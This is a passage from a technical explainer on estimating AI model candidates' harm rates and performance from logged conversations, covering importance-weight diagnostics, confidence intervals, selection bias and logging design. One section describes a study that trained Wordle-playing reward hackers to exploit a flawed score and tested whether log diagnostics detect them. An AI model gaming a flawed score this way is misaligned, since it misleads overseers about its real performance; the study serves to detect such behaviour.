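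The developer can still learn how often the candidate would ask the question, because the logged conversations include the moments at which it would do so, but can't learn what would happen afterwards. If the old assistant had asked the question once in 10,000 conversations, a log of a million would contain about 100 examples of how customers respond, enough for a rough estimate.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by running the candidates to count how often each one visits each state and action. Each estimate of a visit probability d only has to be within ε or d/4 of the true value, whichever margin is larger. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for estimating a value to within ε. But a developer who won't expose customers to the candidates can't use this method. An evaluator who is free to run them could use the same runs to measure each candidate's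 harm rate directly, to the same rough accuracy, because a harm rate is also a probability.

### Diagnostics from the weights

Developers usually judge coverage from the observed weights. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists three signs of a healthy estimate: an effective sample size close to the size of the log, a narrow confidence interval, and weights that average close to 1.

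Effective sample size, defined in the previous section, falls when a few episodes have most of the total weight. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) mentions a stricter alternative, the reciprocal of the largest normalised weight. For a typical log of 10,000 refund requests, this is about 500 for B, because a single typed-account refund makes up 1/500 of B's total weight. The usual formula gives about 1,900.

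The second moment of the weights is finite only if their tail index κ exceeds 2, where the chance of a weight above t falls in proportion to t^(−κ) for large t. The index is about 3.8 for the candidate that retries with probability 0.6 and about 1.5 for the candidate that retries with probability 0.8. To estimate κ, the Hill estimator takes the largest observed weights, averages the logarithms of their ratios to a cut-off just below them, and takes the reciprocal of that average.

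The mean weight measures something different. Written out for one context, its expectation is

$$\mathbb E_\mu[w]=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the share of the candidate's behaviour that the log could contain. With shared support, it is exactly 1. In the earlier case where the old assistant never refunded a typed-in account, B's weights averaged 0.8 because B would do so in 20% of conversations, and none of those could be in the log. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so from such a log B's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.203.

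For an episode of several steps, the expected product of the first h ratios is the probability that the candidate has taken only actions available to the old assistant in those h steps. The candidate with the new question would have a mean weight of about 0.7 by the end of the conversation. Calculating the mean at each step would show when the candidate starts taking actions that were unavailable to the old assistant.

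Self-normalising removes this warning because it forces the weights to average 1. The self-normalised estimate for B in that case is 0.003/0.8, or about 0.004, far below the true 0.103, because it is the harm rate among only the kinds of conversation that the log could contain. A developer who uses the self-normalised estimator should therefore still check the mean of the original weights.

### A healthy sample from a bad log

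All of these diagnostics use only the episodes that happen to be in the log. Return to the candidate that puts 1% on an action with a logged propensity of 10⁻⁶. The chance that a log of 100,000 episodes misses the action altogether is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90 .$$

Suppose the candidate and the old assistant both take one other action the rest of the time, and that only the rare action does harm, half the time. The candidate's true harm rate is 1 in 200. These are the figures the developer would calculate from two equally valid logs:

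| | Action absent (about 90% of logs) | Action appears once (about 9% of logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 100,000 | 119 |
| Largest weight | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| Mean weight | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Estimated harm rate | 0 | 0 or 0.1 |

The diagnostics look good largely when the log happens to miss the one episode that matters. Usually the action does not appear in the log, so every diagnostic looks excellent and the estimate is zero. When the action does appear, the effective sample size drops sharply, and the estimate is still either zero or twenty times too high.

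The mean weight of 0.99 suggests a gap in coverage here only because the other weights are all equal. If they varied as much as B's do, the mean of 100,000 weights would have a standard error of about 0.0065, and a shortfall of 0.01 below 1 would look like noise. With A's steadier weights, the standard error is about 0.0006, so a shortfall of 0.01 would stand out. A shortfall of 0.001 would not, although it could hide a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The mean weight can therefore reveal large gaps in coverage, but gaps the size of a rare harm are hard to distinguish from noise.

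*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) shows a much larger gap in a different application, neural networks trained to draw samples from a complicated distribution. The target has eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions. In the first test, the sampler reproduces one cluster perfectly and misses 87% of the target, yet the effective sample size is 98% to 99.6% of the sample. Trained networks that reached only two of the eight clusters missed 78% to 87% of the target, with effective sample sizes of 91% to 97%. The weights are nearly constant because the sampler fits part of the target so well, a failure the paper calls "structural rather than statistical."

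In that application the target's density is known only up to a constant, so the mean weight can't reveal the gap. But a policy's probabilities are normalised, so an equivalent gap in a log would give a mean weight of about 0.13, which a developer would notice.

Pooling logs from several old assistants doesn't necessarily improve coverage. If five old versions of the shop's assistant all avoided typed-in accounts, their pooled logs would have the same gap as a log from one of them. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) studies estimates that draw on several sampling distributions. The weights can look balanced when several of those distributions cover the same region, so the paper proposes counting how many are effectively distinct.

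### Drawing actions from the candidate

For single decisions, the developer can do a better check by sampling the candidate's choices on logged contexts and calculating the old assistant's probability of each choice. The old model must still be available, because the log holds propensities only for actions the old assistant took. If the candidate has a 1% chance of choosing the rare action, 1,000 samples will contain it about ten times, and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 23,000.

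These draws also estimate the second moment directly, because the average weight under the candidate equals the average squared weight under the log:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[w]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}=\mathbb E_\mu[w^2].$$

In the example, 1,000 actions that included ten rare ones would give an average of about 101, the correct value. Most logs of 100,000 episodes would give 0.98.

The check can miss rare behaviour. If the candidate takes an action once in 100,000 contexts, the developer needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. The check also works only in situations the log already contains, so after the candidate asks its new question, the developer has no customer reply to continue from.

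#### Typical responses from language models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies a related check to language models. The log contains responses from Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The four candidates were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful configuration. GPT-5 scored every response from every policy, which provided a correct ranking to test the estimates against.

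Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged responses that are typical of the candidate. Landesberg and Narayan measure how unlikely each response is under the candidate, per token, and set the cut-off so that 90% of the candidate's own responses count as typical. They recommend against relying on logs alone when this coverage is below 70%.

| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | After smoothing | Typicality coverage | Reported inflation of the standard error |
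|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9× |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6× |

Smoothing replaced the raw weights with steadier ones based on a cheap automated judge's scores. Estimates from the smoothed weights ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that importance weighting can fail even when effective sample size is high. But before smoothing, effective sample size was already below 1% for every candidate that really differed from the logged model, so the problem was detectable then. Nearly equal weights give every candidate an estimate close to the log's average score, which leaves little information for ranking. Evaluators should calculate effective sample size before any such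 adjustment.

The propensities were also unreliable. The copy with a new seed has exactly the same policy as the logged model, so all its weights should be 1 and its effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan had to recompute probabilities by feeding finished responses back through a hosted model, and they say they can't separate the resulting errors from the effects of poor coverage. The reported tail indices for the three changed candidates, between 0.13 and 0.56, can't be the true values either. A true index below 1 would mean an infinite average weight, but exact weights can't average more than 1. Either the recomputed probabilities were wrong or the sample was too small to show the real tail.

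To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan prove a lower limit on the error of importance-weighted estimates. Take any region of contexts and actions that contains a share α of the candidate's behaviour and β of the log. Then

$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\sigma\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for any action in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their choices within it. For B's typed-account refunds, α = 0.2, β = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and χ² = 0. With 10,000 conversations the limit is 0.01, the same as the standard error of the doubly robust estimator with exact predictions in the previous section.

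The choice of region matters for rare harms. If the region includes any action that never does harm, σ is zero and so is the limit. A region made up of the candidate's most typical responses will usually include many such actions. It also leaves out the least typical 10% of the candidate's behaviour, where a rare harm could easily occur.

The formula also suggests that most of the inflation in the paper's experiment came from mismatch within the typical region, not from limited typicality coverage. For the three changed candidates, the factor α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1, while the reported inflation is 24 to 61. The candidate with the new system prompt had the highest coverage of the three and the worst inflation.

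### The Wordle study

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, tested the diagnostics in a setting with exact propensities. The study used one seed and appeared on a public forum, so its results are suggestive at most.

In Wordle, the player has six guesses at a hidden word and learns after each one which letters are in the word and whether they are in the right place. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, with its guesses limited to a list of 156 words so that the probability of each could be calculated. The logging policy was a version of the model trained to play well, except that it explored other words 15% of the time. Every word therefore had a propensity of at least about 0.001 (0.15/156). The log contained 2,000 games.

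The candidates included three reward hackers, meaning policies that do better on a flawed training score while their real performance gets worse. The flawed score gave more credit for correct letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place. A separate score measured real performance and rewarded solving the puzzle in fewer guesses. Reinforcement learning failed to produce a lasting hacker in seven attempts, so the author trained the hackers to imitate a scripted strategy.

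The author used the log to estimate each candidate's average on the flawed score, then ran the candidate to check the estimate. The author treated an estimate as unreliable if its effective sample size was below 5% of the log's size.

| Candidate | Effective sample size | Estimate | Score when run | Largest weight | Share of choices at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 7 | 0.05 |
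| Trained on the flawed score, did not hack | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 29 | 0.02 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 42 | 0.12 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 169 | 0.01 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 2,041 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 64 | 0.15 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 223 | 0.15 |
| Withdrawn hacker | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 15 | 0.12 |

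The estimates were accurate when coverage was good. The estimate for the benign drift policy, which was trained with slightly different settings, was 0.397, and two separate live evaluations gave 0.385 and 0.401. The log also correctly showed that the worse player would score lower than the deployed policy.

All three hackers had an effective sample size that rounds to 0.00 as a fraction of the log, which means fewer than 10 useful games out of 2,000. Exploration guaranteed all three grades of coverage because it capped the weight of any single guess at about 1,040. But the weights multiply across guesses, so six guesses can reach a weight of about 10¹⁸, and a limit that high doesn't help with only 2,000 games.

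An estimate could be accurate even when its effective sample size had collapsed. The self-normalised estimates for the better player and the severe hacker matched their live scores to three decimal places, while the mild hacker's was 0.12 too low. Without the live runs, the developer could not have known which estimates were accurate.

The largest weight is also misleading on its own. The withdrawn hacker met the author's test for hacking at first, but repeat runs of the same training recipe showed no real loss of performance. Its largest weight was only 15. The squared weights can't sum to more than the largest weight times the total weight, so the mean weight is at most the largest weight times the effective sample size as a share of the log. If the table's figures refer to whole games, the mean weight here was below 0.08, although its expectation was 1. The weights looked moderate because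 the log had missed nearly all of the games that would have had large weights. The unnormalised estimate is consistent with this, at 0.113 compared with the candidate's live score of 0.563.

#### Distance or hacking?

Effective sample size did not separate hackers from benign candidates, although the author first expected it to. The better player had changed a great deal, for the better, and its effective sample size of 0.03 was also below the threshold. The withdrawn hacker's collapse is further evidence that effective sample size measures distance from the logging policy.

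A fairer test needed a benign policy about as far from the log as a hacker. Lowering the drift policy's sampling temperature to 0.80 made the variance of its weights similar to the variance for the hacker that solves more games. This control also played better than the logging policy. The log was then split into 20 parts, and six diagnostics were calculated on each: effective sample size, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight held by the top 1% of games, the largest weight, the variance, and the estimated score.

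The first three separated the two policies perfectly. But to count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the gap between the flawed score and real performance than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six did. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in magnitude against a required 0.50. Even that is weak evidence, because the gap was estimated using the same unreliable weights.

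The perfect separation probably reflects a difference in coverage. The benign control tended to have the higher variance across the 20 parts but still had the larger effective sample size, which is possible only if its mean weight was higher. The hacker's lower mean weight implies that more of its behaviour was missing from the log. The post doesn't report mean weights, so this can't be checked directly.

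#### The exploration floor

The last column of the table gives the share of a candidate's choices that fall on words the logging policy would pick almost only when exploring. This share was at most 0.05 for the benign candidates, 0.12 for the worse player, and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. It was only 0.01 for the better player, which therefore differed from the logging policy mainly in how often it chose words that the logging policy would also pick without exploring. The author suggests using this statistic to decide which candidates to test live first.

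The withdrawn hacker weakens the pattern, because its floor share was 0.12, equal to the worse player's, even though its real performance was about the same as that of the model from which all the candidates were trained. All the hackers also learned to exploit the same flawed score by imitating versions of the same script, and the experiment included none that sticks to plausible words. The shop's equivalent of that missing hacker is the candidate in the earlier payment-screen example, which doubles the harm rate just by opening that screen more often. None of its choices need be unusual, so its floor share could be zero.

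## Making claims about all candidates at once from a fixed log

Coverage diagnostics can show a developer that an estimate is unreliable. To choose among twenty candidates, the developer also needs to know how far each estimate could be from the truth. A margin of error that is right for one candidate is too narrow to hold for all twenty at once.

### An interval for one candidate

A confidence interval is a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over repeated logs. The simplest one for importance weighting uses Hoeffding's inequality. Every weighted score lies between 0 and the largest weight, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

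$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In their lecture notes, Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe this as crude, because one large weight sets the margin even if the candidate and the logging policy nearly always agree. They improve it with Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance σ² of a single weighted score:

$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\,w_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

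The largest weight is now divided by n instead of √n, so in a large log the variance matters most. For 10,000 refund requests and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.021 for A, 0.27 for B and 1.36 for C. C's margin is useless, since a harm rate can't exceed 1. Bernstein's margin is 0.0027 for A, 0.043 for B and 0.22 for C. In practice the developer has to estimate σ² from the log, which makes the constants somewhat larger.

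Both bounds become too loose to be useful when episodes are long, because the largest possible weight is a product of many ratios. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show this on a 20-step version of Mountain Car with 100,000 logged episodes. The estimated value was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest weighted score observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

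| Method | 95% lower limit on the value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Bernstein with estimated variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed score) | 0.055 |
| Truncated Bernstein | 0.154 |

The truncated version is their own. It replaces each weighted score X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Truncation can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the average of Y is also a lower limit on the value:

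$$V(\pi)\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A low threshold discards too much of the score, while a high one leaves the range huge. The best value in this test was about 100. The guarantee fails if the same episodes are used to choose the threshold and compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose the threshold on a twentieth of the log and compute the bound on the rest.

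For a harm rate the developer needs an upper limit, but truncating the weights of harmful episodes would bias the estimate downward. The developer can instead score each harmless episode 1, find a lower limit on the harmless rate, and subtract it from 1. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit holds even without shared support, so the upper limit holds too, in effect counting all behaviour missing from the log as harmful. In the earlier case where the old assistant never refunded a typed-in account, B's upper limit would approach 0.203 as the log grew, above the true rate of 0.103. However, this method gives noisier estimates for candidates that the log covers well. For A, the standard error rises from 0.0008 to 0.0019, even before truncation.

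Guarantees like these require a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also simulated an advertising agent using data from a large company's website. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. It took two million episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

Jiang and Li observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead. Another option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), earlier work found that bootstrapping could improve data efficiency by an order of magnitude, though the resulting limits are only approximate.

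Approximate intervals are risky for harm rates. A log of 100 refund requests has a 55% chance of containing no harmful conversations. In that case, both the normal approximation and the bootstrap would give B an interval from 0 to 0, even though its true harm rate is 0.103.

All of these methods also require episodes to be independent, but an agent that learns between episodes violates this requirement. Agarwal and Kakade describe an agent that looks at its first context and then, with equal probability, commits permanently to either the good action or the bad one. Its expected score is 0.5, but a single log of any length gives an estimate of 1 or 0. An assistant that carries memories from one customer to the next could cause a similar problem.

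### From one candidate to many

If the developer computes twenty separate 95% intervals, on average one will miss the true value. The usual correction is the union bound. The developer allows each of the K intervals a failure probability of δ/K, so the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, δ, however strongly their errors depend on each other.

In the formulas above, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2K/δ). At δ = 0.05 this is 3.7 for one candidate, 6.7 for twenty and 8.3 for a hundred. The Bernstein margins for 10,000 refund requests become:

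| Number of candidates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 0.061 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.069 | 0.34 |

Going from one candidate to a hundred widens the margins by about 60%. Coverage matters far more, since C's margin is about 80 times A's in every row. The gap is far larger in the earlier 20-step example with whole-episode weights.

The developer should therefore give each candidate its own interval. Agarwal and Kakade's result for many policies uses the single largest weight across the whole set. For A, B and C, that weight is 100, which would give A a Hoeffding margin of 1.5, compared with 0.024 using A's own largest weight.

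The number of candidates is cheap only because it enters through a logarithm, and some bounds lack this property. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) argues that Bernstein's inequality is hardly applicable when the weights have no upper limit, and offers a bound that requires only a finite second moment. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}{\delta\,n}}.$$

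For the candidate that retries failed refunds with probability 0.6, whose second moment is 1.14, the margin with 10,000 episodes is 0.047. For a margin that holds for a hundred such candidates at once, the figure would be 0.48, ten times wider. Truncating the weights makes the margin for lower limits grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates again.

### Errors that move together

All the candidates' estimates use the same episodes, so their errors are correlated. In the refund example, the correlation is 0.87 between A and B and 0.998 between B and C, because the estimates for B and C depend almost entirely on the same 50 or so harmful typed-account refunds. If a log happened to contain 60 of them instead of 50, the estimate would be too high by 0.001 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.1 for C.

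This can make comparisons more precise. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, behaves like B but refunds typed-in accounts 22% of the time instead of 20%, and sends fewer plain replies. Its true harm rate is 0.113, compared with B's 0.103. The separate standard errors are 0.016 and 0.014, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference directly:

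$$\hat V_\Delta(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)-\pi_2(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Card refunds don't affect the difference between B and D, because both issue them equally often. Plain replies never do harm, so the difference comes only from typed-account refunds. The estimated difference is 0.01 on average with a standard error of 0.0014, which is enough to show clearly that D is worse. A live test with 10,000 conversations for each candidate would have a standard error of 0.0044, so here the old log gives a more precise estimate than the new data would.

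Jeunen and Ustimenko also subtract a constant from every score. This introduces no bias because the differences in weights average zero. The best constant reduces the standard error in this example to 0.0010.

Pairing doesn't always help, because the difference has a lower variance than the first policy's estimate only if the variance of the second policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance between the two. C and B meet this condition, but the standard error of their difference is still 0.056 because they take the dangerous action at very different rates.

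In the simulations reported by Jeunen and Ustimenko, pairing increased the chance of detecting a real difference. In one set of them, the separate intervals overlapped in every setting, so comparing them never detected a difference. Checking for overlap is a weak baseline, though, because two values can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. With plain importance weighting, pairing improves only the stated uncertainty, not the estimated difference.

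Their live tests, on a video platform, used lower limits as training objectives. A policy trained to maximise a lower limit on its difference from the existing policy raised the target metric by 0.14% to 0.32%. A policy trained to maximise a lower limit on its own value raised the metric by 0.04% to 0.27%. The tests were separate and the intervals overlap, so they don't establish that training on the difference produces better policies.

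Shared errors also make agreement between candidates misleading. Suppose the old assistant took some action once in 10,000 conversations, and fifteen of the twenty candidates would take it 2% of the time. The one logged example has a weight of 200 for each of those fifteen. If it ended in harm, it would add 0.02 to all fifteen estimated harm rates, and the developer might see fifteen warnings that all come from the same conversation.

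### The winner's estimate

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because a candidate is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Only errors that differ between candidates cause this problem, and they are largest for candidates the log covers poorly.

Suppose ten candidates would each solve 72% of customers' problems, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Ten others would each solve 70%, but the log covers them badly, so their estimates have a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate among the well-covered candidates averages 72.8%, and the highest among the others averages 77.7%. In about 97% of logs, the candidate with the highest estimate overall is one of the worse, badly covered ones. The developer would expect it to solve about 78% of problems,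 but it would solve 70%.

When candidates are compared by harm rate, the one with the lowest estimate wins, and that estimate tends to be too low. In the 20-step example with whole-episode weights, the winner would almost certainly be C, the most dangerous candidate.

One remedy is to choose the candidate with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate (or, for harms, the lowest upper limit). To be 95% confident in all twenty lower limits at once, the developer sets each one about 2.8 standard errors below its estimate. The highest lower limit among the well-covered candidates then averages 71.4%, and the developer chooses a badly covered candidate only about 1% of the time. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) builds lower limits of this kind around the self-normalised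 estimator. It reports tighter intervals and better choices than the main alternatives on synthetic and real data.

However, the developer will often reject a good candidate that differs from the old assistant. If one of the badly covered candidates would really solve 80% of problems, it would still lose to the well-covered ones about 86% of the time.

The developer can also set a minimum performance level. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. To use it, the developer must be prepared to release none of the candidates.

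Alternatively, the developer can choose the winner on one half of the log and estimate its value on the other half. This estimate has no selection bias and needs no correction for the number of candidates, but it uses only half the data. Halving the log widens the Bernstein margin exactly as much as doubling ln(2/δ), whereas the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ). The two margins are equal when K = 2/δ, or 40 candidates at δ = 0.05. With twenty candidates, the union bound on the full log therefore gives the narrower interval, and it also covers the other candidates.

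The second half can also be used only once. If the developer dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same episodes, selection bias returns. Splitting the log does not fill gaps in coverage either, because both halves come from the same assistant and have the same gaps.

### Policies chosen after seeing the log

A developer may also use the log to write new candidates, which can produce much larger errors than choosing from a short list. In the refund example, about 59 of the 10,000 logged conversations end in harm. Someone could write a policy that recognises those exact conversations and takes a different action in each. Its estimated harm rate would be zero, but it would be no safer with new customers.

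Uniform convergence limits this by making every estimate in a whole class of policies accurate at the same time. For a class Π of N policies, the result of Agarwal and Kakade for single decisions is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Since every estimate is within the margin, so is the estimate for whichever policy the developer picks, even after studying the log. The policy with the highest estimate is also within twice the margin of the best in the class.

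The developer has to fix the class before looking at the log, and N has to include the policies the developer tried and discarded. Suppose a system prompt has 20 optional instructions, which gives about a million possible prompts. The logarithm is then 17.6, compared with 3.7 for a single candidate, so the Hoeffding margin is only 2.2 times as wide if the largest weight is the same. But some prompts in a class that large will probably have poor coverage, which is another reason to select by individual lower limits.

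Counting policies stops being useful if the developer trains the model's parameters on the log. For a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 78 billion. Even with a largest weight of 1, a margin of 0.01 would require nearly 400 trillion conversations. Theorists have subtler measures of how rich a class of policies is, but testing the trained model on held-out episodes is simpler. The same applies if the developer keeps rewriting a prompt in response to its latest estimate, because that leaves no fixed list of policies to count.

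### Checks against live results

Recommender systems provide some of the best tests of these methods, because companies can compare estimates from a log with the results of running the policy. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Aihara and colleagues published logs from two policies that a Japanese fashion site ran side by side for a week in 2019. One recommended items at random and the other used a learning algorithm. In the main campaign, which had 80 items, users clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of the algorithm's.

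Saito and colleagues used the algorithm's log to estimate the random policy's click rate. With 10,000 records, importance weighting had a typical error of 0.19 percentage points, more than the real gap of 0.15 points between the policies. With 300,000 records, the error was 0.05 points, small enough to tell the policies apart.

The best estimator also depended on the size of the log. In the men's and women's campaigns, a model that predicts clicks did best with 10,000 records, and a doubly robust estimator with reduced weights did best with 300,000. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) shows how to choose an estimator by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the log and tests on another. The fashion data include only two policies, so they can't be used to test how well a log can identify the best of many.

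More recently, *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared a year of A/B tests with estimates from logs. Adyen is a payments company whose system adjusts the details of a transaction to make a bank more likely to approve it. The existing system normally takes the action it predicts will do best, so the estimates relied on the share of traffic where it explored other actions with known propensities.

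Ordinary and self-normalised importance weighting had correlations above 0.8 with the live results every week. The doubly robust estimator's correlation was near zero, and the direct method's was negative. Egg suggests that the outcome model was inadequate and also spoiled the doubly robust estimates. With 300,000 records from the fashion data, however, doubly robust estimation did about as well as importance weighting or better.

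The Adyen result is encouraging, but Egg works for the company and doesn't give the number of tests. A correlation of 0.8 also leaves about a third of the variation in live results unexplained, and it would be just as high if every estimate were too optimistic by the same amount. The result therefore supports using logs to rank variants more than to predict their exact performance.

Egg recommends keeping the live test and using log estimates to decide which variants enter it. He worries most about rejecting a good variant, because nobody would discover the mistake, while an A/B test would catch a bad variant that got through. For harms, the developer should screen more strictly and start the live test with very little traffic, because a dangerous assistant that passes the screening would reach real customers. The published checks also concern single decisions and fairly common outcomes;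 even a click rate of 0.35% is 35 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

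## Collecting one log that serves many candidates

Every method so far assumes that the log has already been collected. A developer who has not yet collected one can choose a logging policy that tries the actions on which the candidates differ. If the candidates mostly agree, the developer can learn nearly as much about each of them from one such log as from a log of the same size collected with that candidate alone.

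### Choosing what to sample

Chen and colleagues start from the variance of the marginalised estimator. When the score at each step lies between 0 and 1, a candidate's variance is at most H times the sum of its second moments over the H steps. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound then give the number of episodes needed for all K candidates, which depends mainly on the candidate with the largest second moment. The best distribution to sample from at step h is therefore

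$$\mu_h^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\ \max_{k}\ \sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi_k}(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

This is a minimax problem: it makes the log as good as possible for the candidate that it serves worst.

Suppose ten candidates face a single decision. Each takes the same common action with probability 0.95, and otherwise takes a private action that no other candidate uses. If the log gives the common action probability c and divides the rest equally among the ten private actions, every candidate's second moment is

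$$\frac{0.95^2}{c}+\frac{0.05^2}{(1-c)/10}.$$

The second moment is smallest, about 1.23, at c = 0.86. One shared log therefore requires about 1.23 times as much data as evaluating a single candidate live, whereas ten separate evaluations require 10 times as much. In the best log, each private action appears 1.4% of the time. Giving each candidate a tenth of the traffic instead would lower that to 0.5% and raise the second moment to 1.45.

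For K candidates that share a common action with probability p, the minimum is (p + √K(1 − p))². This is the amount of data the best shared log needs, as a multiple of what one candidate needs:

| Probability of the common action | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.50 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

If candidates have nothing in common, sharing a log doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to evaluate them. The best log for ten such candidates has ten equal parts, each useful for only one candidate.

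Long episodes also reduce the saving if the developer weights whole conversations. Ten candidates that agree 95% of the time at each step will all take the common action throughout a 20-step conversation only 36% of the time. The best shared log then needs 5.7 times one candidate's data instead of 1.23 times. Marginalised weights avoid this loss only if the same situations recur across conversations.

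Splitting traffic equally among the candidates can be a much worse choice than it was in the example. Dann and colleagues describe a case in which all the candidates but one take the same first action. With nineteen similar checkpoints and one that differs, an equal split would give the differing candidate's action 5% of the log and that candidate a second moment of 20. Giving each action half the log reduces the worst second moment to 2, however many similar checkpoints there are.

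The environment limits what a developer can sample. Suppose half of all customers dispute the assistant's first answer, whatever it says, and ten candidates respond to a dispute in ten different ways but otherwise behave identically. In the minimax solution, disputes would make up 76% of the log and the second moment would be 4.3. No logging policy can make more customers dispute the answer, so the lowest achievable second moment is 5.5. Chen and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the ideal distribution may be unattainable, and they therefore restrict the search to distributions that some mixture of policies can produce. Their appendix gives the share of disputes in the minimax solution for K candidates as K²/(1 + K²), which does not minimise their objective. The correct share is √K/(1 + √K), but their conclusion still holds.

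### Reusing outcomes where candidates agree

Dann and colleagues reduce the data they need, without importance weights, by building one trajectory for every candidate in each round. All K candidates begin in the same situation, and the evaluator groups them by the action they would take. The evaluator takes each group's action once, and every candidate in the group shares the observed outcome. The candidates then regroup by their next actions, and this repeats until the episode ends.

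Each candidate's trajectory has the same distribution as if the candidate had run alone, so the evaluator can average that candidate's scores over the rounds. The trajectories of different candidates are correlated, but the union bound still holds. The amount of data a round requires is the number of distinct situation–action pairs it visits. Dann and colleagues call the average of this number the expected disagreement. It equals H if the candidates always agree, and it can't exceed KH.

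Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the method for requiring deterministic candidates. An evaluator might avoid this restriction by giving every candidate the same random number at each decision. In the ten-candidate example, all ten would then take the common action in 95% of rounds and ten different private actions in the other 5%. That averages 1.45 outcomes per round instead of 10.

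A bigger obstacle is that the evaluator must be able to start from any situation. Some simulators allow this, but a developer can't return a customer to the middle of a conversation. For each situation that matters, Dann and colleagues find the candidate that reaches it most often. The evaluator runs that candidate until the situation arises, then takes the action under study. If that candidate opens the payment screen in 1% of conversations, it takes about 100 conversations to observe each outcome on that screen.

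The resulting number of episodes is

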